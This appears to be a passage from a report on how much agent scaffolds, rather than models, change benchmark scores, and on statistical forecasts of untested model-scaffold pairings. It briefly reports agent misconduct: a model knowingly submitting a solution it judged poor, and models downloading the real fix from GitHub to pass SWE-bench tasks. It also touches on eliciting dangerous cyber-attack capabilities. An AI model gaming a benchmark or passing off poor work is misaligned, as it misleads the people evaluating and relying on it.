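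OpenAI's post-training added about three times as many points as METR's scaffolding, roughly the same gain as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 inside the best scaffold. The 8-point gain from METR's scaffolding was not statistically significant. Each success rate had a margin of error of about 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could have been anywhere from about zero to 16 points. Two popular agents of the time, AutoGPT and a version of the simple ReAct design, did noticeably worse than METR's most basic agent with the same model, so an ill-suited scaffold can evidently lower performance by more than a good one raises it.

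METR listed reasons why the true gains might be smaller or larger. It had included some groups of tasks only after seeing a similar agent succeed at them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so weak prompts may explain part of the jump from 5% to 30%. The gains could be larger because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried. OpenAI may also have trained its model mainly on everyday work, which would leave more room for improvement on dangerous tasks. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for such work, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

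### A narrowing range on software repairs

In 2023 there was reason to expect gains to grow as models improved, because Davidson and colleagues had observed that larger models often benefited more from enhancements, including Toolformer's tools and chain of thought. METR's result suggests that gains can also shrink, because developers can train a model to do what a scaffold used to do. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. If so, a scaffold that supplies a plan should help less, because the model would have made one anyway.

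The best long-running evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes pass tests it cannot see. Guo and colleagues collected the published resolve rates, the shares of problems solved, for models in various scaffolds. The table leaves out the private scaffolds that developers use for the results they announce.

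| Model | Scaffolds compared | Lowest and highest resolve rate | Spread in percentage points | Spread in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% to 38.8% | 15.6 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6% to 53.6% | 20.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 52.8% to 63.2% | 10.4 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 64.9% to 72.4% | 7.5 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 3 | 73.2% to 77.6% | 4.4 | 0.24 |

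Percentage points alone would be misleading here. An agent that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve, so the spread would shrink even if scaffolds were as useful as ever. The last column allows for this by using the logit of each resolve rate $p$,

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The spread still falls from about 0.8 to 0.2, so the ceiling does not explain all of the narrowing. The ceiling might lie below 100% if some of the tasks are faulty. But even if a tenth of them were impossible, the spread would still fall, from about 0.9 to 0.4.

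The comparison has other weaknesses, since six scaffolds will usually cover a wider range of scores than three, and the last row combines two models. It is fairer to compare the two scaffolds that both appear with three successive models. One is mini-SWE-agent, the program of about 100 lines, and the other is a fuller version of SWE-agent with editing tools. The fuller scaffold scored 10.4 points higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4. In logits, its advantage fell from 0.43 to 0.35 and then 0.27, a smaller decline than in the earlier comparison. With 500 tasks, each gap has a standard error of about three points, so the decline could still be partly due to chance.

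With Opus 4.5, the tiny mini-SWE-agent scaffold reached 76.8%. OpenHands, a much richer public system with a web browser and an interactive Python session, reached 77.6%, only 0.8 points higher. Anthropic reported a larger gain, to 80.9%, with its own private scaffold. Guo and colleagues attribute such advantages of a few points to prompt design, selection among candidate solutions and extra computation.

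In February 2026 METR published a comparison that addresses a common objection to its measurements. METR estimates *time horizons*, the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It usually uses two general scaffolds. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. In Triframe, one call to the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and further calls rate them. Critics suspected that horizons would be much longer with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more effort into.

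METR found no statistically significant difference between the commercial scaffold Claude Code and ReAct with Opus 4.5, or between the commercial scaffold Codex and Triframe with GPT-5. It repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each scaffold would come out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. In earlier checks with other models, METR had also seen no major improvement from the commercial scaffolds.

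Part of the reason may be that both products are mainly for people who check on the work as it proceeds, whereas METR's tasks involve no human. For example, Codex with GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering to do further work for a user who was not there. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 sometimes followed its plan to the last step, identified the solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also acknowledged that its adaptation of the two products was rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might do better. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The comparison is good evidence against a large hidden gain on this kind of task, but it does not rule out a modest one.

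### Where the spread is still wide

The results were different on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks on which a new scaffold had raised GPT-5.4's score. Guo and colleagues compared public submissions that used the same model in different scaffolds. For the 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 percentage points.

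| Model | Lowest and highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Spread in percentage points | Spread in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% to 49.6% | 15.7 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% to 78.4% | 13.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% to 76.4% | 18.4 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% to 80.2% | 20.8 | 1.02 |

The later models score much higher than GPT-5, but their spreads in logits are at least as wide. Opus 4.6 scored lowest with Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest with Google's Gemini CLI, so again a developer's own product doesn't show the best its model can do.

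These results come from a competition whose entrants chose what to submit, and some may have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran a more controlled comparison on 50 tasks from a related benchmark, with two models and three general-purpose open-source scaffolds. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. But tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Scaffolds with similar success rates can therefore perform very differently under a tight budget, and a forecaster who looks only at success rates will miss improvements in efficiency.

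In web browsing, the spread between scaffolds started much wider and has narrowed somewhat. On WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar sites, GPT-4o scored from 19.2% to 54.6% depending on the scaffold, according to Guo and colleagues. The much newer Gemini 3 Pro scored from 51.2% to 71.6%. In logits, the spread fell from 1.6 to 0.9, which is still wider than any spread on SWE-bench Verified.

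In one benchmark of office work, the strongest model's scores varied most between scaffolds. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 67 workplace tasks involving documents in several languages, such as reviewing contracts and preparing production reports. Every model worked in the same four scaffolds, with a half-hour limit per task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code, the highest score in the study, and 0.698 in Codex, a gap of 22.5 points. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, had a gap of 18.8 points between its best and worst scaffolds. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four.

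Much of the 22.5-point gap seems to come from pairing Anthropic's model with a rival company's software, so the gap does not show how much Claude Code helps models in general. Codex was not simply a bad scaffold for this work, because GLM-5.2 did better in Codex than in Claude Code. A wide spread can mean that a good scaffold adds a lot or that an unsuitable one lowers the score, and only the first suggests that future scaffolds will raise the best score.

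The size of the gap also depends on the scoring. Li and colleagues gave partial credit for each task and ranked every pairing by its best complete run out of three. When they instead took the best of the three attempts at each task, Opus 4.8 scored 0.927 in Claude Code and 0.786 in Codex, which reduces the gap to 14.1 points. So in Codex the model could sometimes do work that it failed to do in its best complete run. Part of the gap was a difference in reliability, which repeated attempts and a good way of choosing among them might make up for.

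### Nine months of model progress

Metaculus, a platform for predicting future events, measures gains in another unit, time. It holds tournaments in which programmers enter bots that estimate the probabilities of events such as company filings and election results. Metaculus also enters simple bots of its own as a baseline for the more elaborate ones. Each simple bot searches the internet, gives its model the same short prompt five times and combines the answers.

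In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat their baselines by 5 to 11 points per question, according to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). The points measure how much better a forecast was than those of the other participants. Leading models with no special scaffold were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the bots' gains equalled roughly six to twelve months of model progress, which Metaculus summarises as nine months. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) adds the condition "but only on top of the right model", since no prompting strategy it tested brought a weaker model up to the frontier.

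The nine-month estimate probably overstates what a typical programmer can achieve, because it uses the five best of many bots, and some of them will have been lucky. It also assumes that models improve at a steady rate. Its advantage over a compute-equivalent gain is that the bots made their forecasts before the events happened, so nobody could choose a flattering set of questions with known answers.

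Metaculus's results also seem to show scaffolds becoming more important as models improve. After its spring 2025 tournament, in which its best simple bot came 2nd out of 96, Metaculus concluded that the model mattered more than the scaffold. The equivalent bot came 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, according to *FutureEval spring results*. Metaculus sees these results as a clear shift in how well models can use forecasting scaffolds.

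The ranks are weaker evidence than they look. Both 14th out of 134 and 18th out of 173 are about the top 10%, so the simple bots lost ground in 2025, but their relative position then stayed about the same. By spring 2026, the best simple bot was also running on an older model, GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten top-scoring programmers who answered Metaculus's survey had used GPT-5.4. Some of scaffolding's apparent advantage may have come from the newer model.

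A similar problem affects the conclusion of Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covered 39 developers after the autumn tournament. It found that scaffolding makes a much larger difference when everyone uses a frontier model. That would happen even if scaffolds had not improved. When some bots run on strong models and others on weak ones, the models account for most of the variation in scores. Once everyone has a strong model, the remaining variation must come from elsewhere, so the share due to scaffolds can grow even if a good scaffold adds the same number of points as before.

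### How much ability is still unused?

Researchers disagree about how much more people could get out of existing models. Those who expect large gains argue that developers move on to the next model long before anyone has fully explored the last. People discovered most of what GPT-3 could do only after OpenAI released it. Companies have also worked hard on coding agents, which earn them money, and much less on agents that run a shop or operate a graphical interface. On this view, an expert's inability to name a missing technique today is weak evidence that none exists, because experts three years ago could not have named many of the techniques now in use.

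Tests of larger token budgets give some support to this side. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attempted two simulated attacks, on a corporate network and an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This took no particular skill from the person running the agent. AISI's other cybersecurity tests with larger budgets had similar results.

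The sceptics reply that buying more computation is different from finding abilities a model already has, and that returns per dollar may be poor. They also argue that reinforcement learning has already brought out much of the ability that was easy to reach, at least on tasks like those used in training. METR's two experiments support them. Many remaining failures, such as failing to fix a difficult bug in unfamiliar code, look like weak reasoning, and it is hard to see which tool would fix that.

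One way to test the two views is to put an older model in the best available scaffold and see how far it catches up with newer ones. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.6% in the best public scaffold, about what its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored in the minimal one. The next model, Sonnet 4, scored 64.9% in the minimal scaffold, so good scaffolding helped about as much as one new generation of models, and less than two. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 scored 49.6% in its best scaffold, far below the 64.7% that GPT-5.3-Codex scored in its worst. On WebArena, however, GPT-4o scored 54.6% in a specialised web agent, more than the 51.2% that Gemini 3 Pro, a model released about a year and a half later, scored in a general one.

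These comparisons support the sceptics on software and command-line work, and their opponents on web browsing. They also tend to understate reserves, because programmers mostly stop building scaffolds for a model once a better one appears. The best recorded score for GPT-5 therefore reflects a few months of effort, whereas the owner of a stolen copy might spend years trying to get the most out of it.

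For tasks that nobody has studied closely, a cautious forecaster can borrow an estimate from tasks that developers have trained models to do. If a model handles day-long programming jobs but fails at disorganised office work of the same length, the forecaster assumes that a better scaffold could close the gap. This will often overestimate the model's abilities, since programming comes with tests and clear goals that other work lacks. It could also underestimate them, because the model might have an unusual talent in an area that no developer has trained or tested, and the forecaster could not detect that from its programming score.

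## Can the score of an untested model and scaffold be predicted?

Suppose a company has tested one language model in two scaffolds and a second model in only the first. Before paying to test the second model in the second scaffold, it might try to estimate the score from those three results. This is the easiest kind of score forecast because the model, scaffold and benchmark all exist and only the combination is untested. The estimate is worth some effort because a full run on SWE-bench Verified costs roughly $350 to $500.

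### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Exam designers have a similar problem when students sit different papers, since 60% on a hard paper can take more skill than 80% on an easy one. Their standard solution is *item response theory*, which gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the record of who answered what correctly. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, someone of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

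$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

Equivalently, the logit of $P$ is $\theta - \beta$. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when ability is two units higher. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded answers most probable.

On an AI benchmark, agents take the place of students and tasks take the place of questions. But the plain Rasch model gives each agent a single ability, which is no help with an agent that nobody has tested. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, therefore split the ability into a part for the model, $\theta_m$, and a part for the scaffold, $\theta_s$. For task $j$,

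$$\text{logit}(P) = \theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j.$$

If a model has ability 1.0, a scaffold has ability 0.5 and a task has difficulty 1.2, the logit is 1.0 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the agent should succeed 57% of the time. This prediction can be made without running the model in this scaffold, as long as each has been tested in some other agent. Averaging the probabilities over all the tasks gives a forecast of the benchmark score.

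Ge and colleagues tested the formula by hiding the results of some agents whose model and scaffold both appeared elsewhere in the data. They measured how often it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 50%. The formula scored 93% on SWE-bench Verified and 92% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A simpler forecast, which used the other agents' success rate on each task as the probability of success, scored 85% and 84%.

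These figures are less impressive than they look, because they measure whether results are in the right order, not whether the overall score is right. The measure also barely distinguishes adding the two abilities from using quite different formulas. When Ge and colleagues hid random results on SWE-bench Verified, adding the abilities gave 93.9% and using only the larger gave 93.7%. A different analysis is needed to test whether abilities add and to find how many points a forecast misses by.

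### Who gets the credit?

If a model appears in only one scaffold, and that scaffold appears with no other model, there is no way to separate their contributions. Suppose their joint ability is 1.5. The model could contribute 1.0 and the scaffold 0.5, or the model 0.2 and the scaffold 1.3, and both splits would fit the results equally well. In the data that Ge and colleagues used to rank scaffolds, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once. These tended to get high ability estimates if they were paired with a strong model and low ones if they were paired with a weak model.

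Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, examined how far this problem extends. The study covers 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, with 83,000 task results, and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 62,682 attempts. In the SWE-bench data, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds had run only one model. (Bulut counted each undisclosed model as a separate one.)

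Bulut added a third term, $\delta_{ms}$, for the particular pairing:

$$\text{logit}(P) = \theta_m + \theta_s + \delta_{ms} - \beta_j.$$

The size of this term measures how much an agent's ability differs from the sum of its model's and scaffold's separate contributions. Bulut then estimated how much of the variance in ability came from models, scaffolds and pairings, first on all the runs and then on a *connected core*. In the core, every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models, so comparisons can separate the effects of models from those of scaffolds.

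| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, core of 35 runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, core of 98 runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is the least trustworthy. For most of its runs, the split between model and scaffold comes almost entirely from the method's assumption that both kinds of effect follow a bell curve. In the other three rows, the model matters most. However, the SWE-bench core has only ten models and ten scaffolds, and its 95% intervals run from 54% to 93% for the model and from 2% to 39% for the scaffold.

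Terminal-Bench is better suited to the question because its makers ran many models in one scaffold, Terminus 2, and other teams ran the same models in their own scaffolds. Bulut removed every Terminus 2 run, estimated the models' abilities from the remaining data, and compared these estimates with the models' actual Terminus 2 scores. For the 25 models with both figures, the correlation was 0.95. So, at least on command-line tasks, a model that does well in other scaffolds is likely to do well in a new one.

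### Abilities almost add up

Dropping the pairing term made Bulut's fit much worse on both benchmarks, so abilities do not simply add. The departures from additivity are moderate. The pairing effect has a standard deviation of 0.54 logits across all the SWE-bench runs and 0.31 on Terminal-Bench, while the model effect on SWE-bench has a standard deviation of 1.29. In the earlier example, a pairing effect of 0.54 would raise the agent's chance of success from 57% to 70%, and an effect of −0.54 would lower it to 44%. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a third of pairings will differ from the forecast by more than 0.54 logits.

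A sum can be badly wrong, as it is for one SWE-bench scaffold made by the software company EPAM. The scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result in the core, 53%. With GPT-4o, it scored only 26%, while two other scaffolds, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, scored 38% to 39% with the same model. A forecaster who had seen EPAM's scaffold only with Claude would have expected it to beat both of them with GPT-4o too.

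In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an earlier copy of the SWE-bench data to test whether one scaffold's lead over another was the same for two different models. The lead differed in six of nine comparisons, after correction for multiple tests. Some of these differences may depend on the unit of measurement. For example, EPAM's lead over SWE-agent fell from 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 51 with Claude Sonnet 4, which had fewer failures left to fix, but the lead might be constant in logits. A change of unit can't explain, however, why EPAM's scaffold went from ahead of Agentless to behind it when the model changed.

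The pairing effect also includes differences unrelated to how well a model suits a scaffold. Liu and colleagues found five cases in which a team had submitted the same scaffold and model, according to the labels, more than once. The median gap between the best and worst of these submissions was 5.4 percentage points. In the most extreme case, three EPAM submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks, presumably because the software had changed under the same label.

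Errors in the data can also have a large effect. Two runs in the SWE-bench files had task results that contradicted their reported scores, and one of them marked every task as unsolved. Bulut excluded both. Including them would have made the estimated variance of the pairing effect more than five times as large.

### How far off are the forecasts?

Bulut then hid whole runs, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted each hidden run's score from its model and scaffold alone. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

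| What the other runs included | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both the model and the scaffold | 7.4 (36 runs) | 4.1 (102 runs) |
| Only one of them | 11.2 (83 runs) | 10.9 (31 runs) |
| Neither | 11.7 (23 runs) | 19.6 (8 runs) |

When both the model and the scaffold are known, the errors are small enough to be useful. Predicting the average score of all agents would have missed by 19.3 points on the same 36 SWE-bench Verified runs and by 18.4 on the 102 Terminal-Bench runs. But predicting the average of the same model's other runs, ignoring the scaffold, works about as well as using both parts, with an error of 7.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench. Knowing the scaffold improved the forecast by less than a point on one benchmark and did not improve it on the other.

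A better formula may not improve the predictions much. Even when the other SWE-bench runs included the same model and scaffold, the average error was 4.6 points, because repeated submissions get different scores. Terminal-Bench scores are easier to predict, both because its rules call for five attempts per task, which averages out some of the luck, and because the effects of particular model-scaffold pairings are smaller.

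The formula's one advantage over a simple average is that it gives a range. Bulut's 95% intervals for new pairings of known parts contained the agent's measured ability 94% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 93% on Terminal-Bench. But the intervals are wide. In the example with a 57% chance of success, the pairing effect alone would produce a 95% range of about 32% to 80%.

Someone who already has the model and the scaffold can predict the score more accurately by running a few tasks. After each result, a program updates its estimate of the agent's ability and picks the unused task whose difficulty is closest to that estimate. With 25 tasks chosen this way, Bulut predicted the full SWE-bench score to within 3.2 points on average, less than half the error of the forecast made without any testing. Ge and colleagues used their forecast as the starting point for a similar test. Someone who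 started without the forecast and picked tasks at random needed about ten tasks to match its accuracy, and after about 40 tasks the forecast no longer helped. Running 500 tasks costs $350 to $500, so ten cost $7 to $10, which is roughly what the forecast is worth to anyone who can run the agent.

### Why another leaderboard gave the opposite answer

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), concluded that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on benchmarks of programming, web browsing, scientific work and other tasks. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost about a hundredfold at the same accuracy. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so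 such a change would equal two years of progress.

They predicted each score, in logits, from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost. These two explained about 52% of the variation. Adding a separate term for each scaffold improved the prediction more than adding one for each model.

Controlling for cost removes part of stronger models' advantage, because they usually cost more to run. It also penalizes scaffolds that waste tokens, even if they solve just as many tasks. Bulut's analysis counts only successes, not cost. Both studies would therefore be right if a scaffold made little difference to the score but a large difference to the cost.

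The choice of baseline scaffold also matters. HAL typically runs each model in a scaffold made for the benchmark and in a general-purpose one, where the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues warn that many of their results are relative to the general-purpose scaffold, which suits some tasks badly. Zhang and colleagues report that on a short version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. A team competing on the main SWE-bench leaderboard was unlikely to submit the weaker agent, so Bulut's data probably contain fewer results from poorly suited scaffolds.

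Most of HAL's specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Their developers may have tailored them to that benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the gains might not carry over to other work. With results from a single benchmark, nobody can tell whether a scaffold is good in general or only suits that test.

A last difference is the range of models. Bulut's SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and models improved so much in that time that they account for most of the variance. Among three current models of similar strength, the scaffold would matter relatively more. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues found that, on questions about long patient histories, the variance from changing the scaffold was 0.64 times the variance from changing the model across all five of their models. With only the three main models, the ratio rose to 1.45.

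Zhang and colleagues chose three models with very similar coding scores and ran each in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench tasks. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Much of this result is due to the design, because the weakest scaffold had no retries, no checking and no way to shorten a long history. The models also swapped ranks in six of nine comparisons, but they were at most five points apart on 100 tasks, so many of these reversals could be chance.

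Whether the model or the scaffold matters more depends on what is being forecast. A forecaster can mostly ignore the scaffold when comparing models several years apart, but not when comparing this year's leading models or estimating what a job will cost.

Whether leaderboard rankings hold across scaffolds also depends on the data. In Bulut's SWE-bench core, two models changed order between scaffolds in only 2 of 15 comparisons. On GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that need web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, Gundlach and colleagues found that two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed, compared with 50% if the order were random.

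### Changing only the scaffold

Leaderboards record what teams chose to submit, so a scaffold may score well only because its developers worked harder. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) avoided this problem by running five models in the same three scaffolds and publishing predictions beforehand. One scaffold was the simple ReAct loop. In another, the model acts in turn as planner, actor and rater. In the third, it writes a complete plan and then carries it out. Each pairing of model and scaffold had three attempts at each of 139 GAIA questions.

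The largest gap was 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude attempts spoiled by a software fault that affected Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had an interactive web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. With Opus, the two scaffolds that shared a set of tools had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct, 1.20 and 1.29 logits, so the tools may explain much of the 28 points. They cannot explain everything, because on the easier questions the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, using the same tools in both scaffolds, did far worse when it had to write a full plan first than when it acted as planner, actor and rater.

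Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Anthropic's models fit this prediction on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The spread between scaffolds has narrowed over time on SWE-bench Verified, but these results suggest that it may not narrow on every kind of task.

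The experiment also shows that an additive forecast can be off by about 15 percentage points. Switching from ReAct to the planner, actor and rater raised Opus's score on the harder questions by about 1.4 logits. GPT-5.5 scored about 76% on those questions with ReAct, so adding the same 1.4 logits gives a forecast of 93% with the planner, actor and rater. Its actual score with them was about 78%.

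In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three widely used scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode). They then reran many of the same agents unchanged, a control that most scaffold comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, an unchanged rerun typically reversed the outcome of 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or vice versa. Changing the scaffold also reversed 13%, while changing the model reversed 26%.

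No scaffold was consistently best. On 445 other tasks, the average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends about 20 times as much introductory text with every call. Costs varied more. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hardest tasks, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, while with Claude Opus 5.5 the cost differed by less than 15% between scaffolds.

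A few pairings did show real differences in score. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds. One likely cause is that some of the model's replies hit a length limit. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent. A forecaster could have predicted the Qwen result by checking how long Qwen's replies tend to be, but not from a general rating of OpenCode.

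These small differences are compatible with Starace's large ones. Liu and Han compared three finished products on a kind of work that developers have trained models to do, and all three let the model read files and run commands. They also cut the agents off from the internet, because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts in early trials. If one scaffold allows such downloads and another prevents them, a leaderboard can show a large scaffold effect that has nothing to do with repairing software.

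Reruns also show that people can easily mistake luck for a scaffold effect. In Liu and Han's first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Anyone who had done only the second run would have reported that gap as real. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, and that a test with 445 tasks detects a true difference of 5 points four times in five. Many published gains from new scaffolds are smaller than 13 points, and some are smaller than 5.

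### What leaderboards would have to record

Forecasting new pairings more accurately will require better records. Liu and colleagues could identify a single model from the label for only 61 of 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions, and they had to clean up many of the names by hand. They ask for a standard entry that lists the model, the scaffold and its version, and the number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues propose a fuller "Harness Card", which would also describe the agent's tools, how it shortens long histories, when it retries and how it checks its work.

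Disclosure alone would not separate the effects of models from those of scaffolds, because each team could still submit a single model-scaffold pairing. Bulut suggests running every new model in one reference scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold. Liu and Han add that every reported difference should come with a rerun of the same agent.

Describing scaffolds by their features could eventually help researchers predict the scores of untested ones. The current formulas represent each scaffold only by a name and a number. Ge and colleagues describe tasks by features such as the complexity of the fix and the knowledge it requires, which lets them estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has tried. To do the same for scaffolds, researchers would need to know what is in them. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, notes that most had no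 documentation of their architecture, and lists the design choices that a controlled experiment would need to vary one at a time.

### A scaffold with no record

The formula of Ge and colleagues gives no forecast for a scaffold that is missing from the data. Bulut's version treats the new scaffold as average, then widens the range to cover how much past scaffolds have differed. For the model with ability 1.0 and the task with difficulty 1.2, as before, the forecast with an unknown scaffold is a 45% chance of success. Even when the model's ability and the task's difficulty are known exactly, the 95% range is about 21% to 71% using the variation Bulut found across all the Terminal-Bench runs, and 7% to 90% using the variation across all the SWE-bench runs.

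This forecast is the same for every scaffold that does not exist yet, whether it is a renamed copy of mini-SWE-agent or an entirely new design. The range is also valid only if future scaffolds resemble past ones. Developers try to fix the flaws in earlier scaffolds, so the next one is not a random draw from the same population. Ge and colleagues add that abilities may stop being additive as companies train more models together with their own scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study that already provides some evidence of this, where models trained on one scaffold's records lost as much as 29 points when moved to another.

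A single number for each scaffold also cannot represent what a new tool does. The formula assumes that a better scaffold raises the logit of success by the same amount on every task, but a calendar helps greatly with questions about dates and not at all with translation. In Bulut's data, no agent had solved 27 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, so the analysis could only rate them as very difficult. If someone builds a tool that makes some of those tasks easy, a forecast based on the old difficulties will give the new agent too little chance of solving them.

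## Can the effect of combining components or agents be predicted?

New scaffolds mostly consist of familiar parts, such as tools, a plan or a memory. A forecaster could therefore test the parts separately and add up their effects to predict how well an agent that nobody has built would perform. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested this idea by running every combination of five components.

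The components are planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, and each is a short block of instructions in the model's prompt. For example, the planning block contains an instruction to work out what the model still needs to know before each action, and the reflection block contains one to check whether the last step helped. The tool block defines commands for searching and for submitting an answer. Each component can be on or off, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible agents. A sixth component would double the number to 64.

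### More or less than the sum of the parts

Liu ran all 32 agents on 100 questions from HotpotQA, with four steps per question, using the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The 8B model scored 0.047 with no components, 0.284 with tools alone (its best result across the 32 agents), and 0.210 with all five components. The 70B model scored 0.369 with tools alone, 0.441 with tools and reflection, and 0.372 with all five.

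If $f$ is the score and $\varnothing$ is the agent with no components, the *interaction* between components $A$ and $B$ is their joint gain minus the sum of their separate gains:

$$I(A,B) = [f(AB)-f(\varnothing)] - [f(A)-f(\varnothing)] - [f(B)-f(\varnothing)].$$

A negative value means the components interfere with each other. For the 8B model, tools alone add 0.237 and reflection alone adds 0.003, so together they would add 0.240 if they didn't interact. They actually add 0.165, an interaction of −0.075. The table shows the same calculation for each component paired with tools.

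| Paired with tools | 8B: sum of gains | 8B: joint gain | 8B: interaction | 70B: sum of gains | 70B: joint gain | 70B: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.200 | 0.157 | −0.043 | 0.237 | 0.298 | +0.061 |
| Memory | 0.265 | 0.133 | −0.132 | 0.286 | 0.311 | +0.025 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.289 | 0.170 | −0.119 | 0.267 | 0.290 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | 0.240 | 0.165 | −0.075 | 0.246 | 0.340 | +0.094 |

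The combined effect of each of the four pairs is smaller than the sum of its separate effects with the 8B model and larger with the 70B model. Predicting the 70B model's interactions from those measured on the 8B model would therefore have given the wrong sign for all four pairs.

Liu uses "interference" more narrowly, for cases where adding a component lowers the score. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same agent. With the 70B model, all five components together gain 0.271, more than the sum of their separate gains (0.232). But this agent does worse than the one with only tools and reflection, so a developer would do better to leave out the other three.

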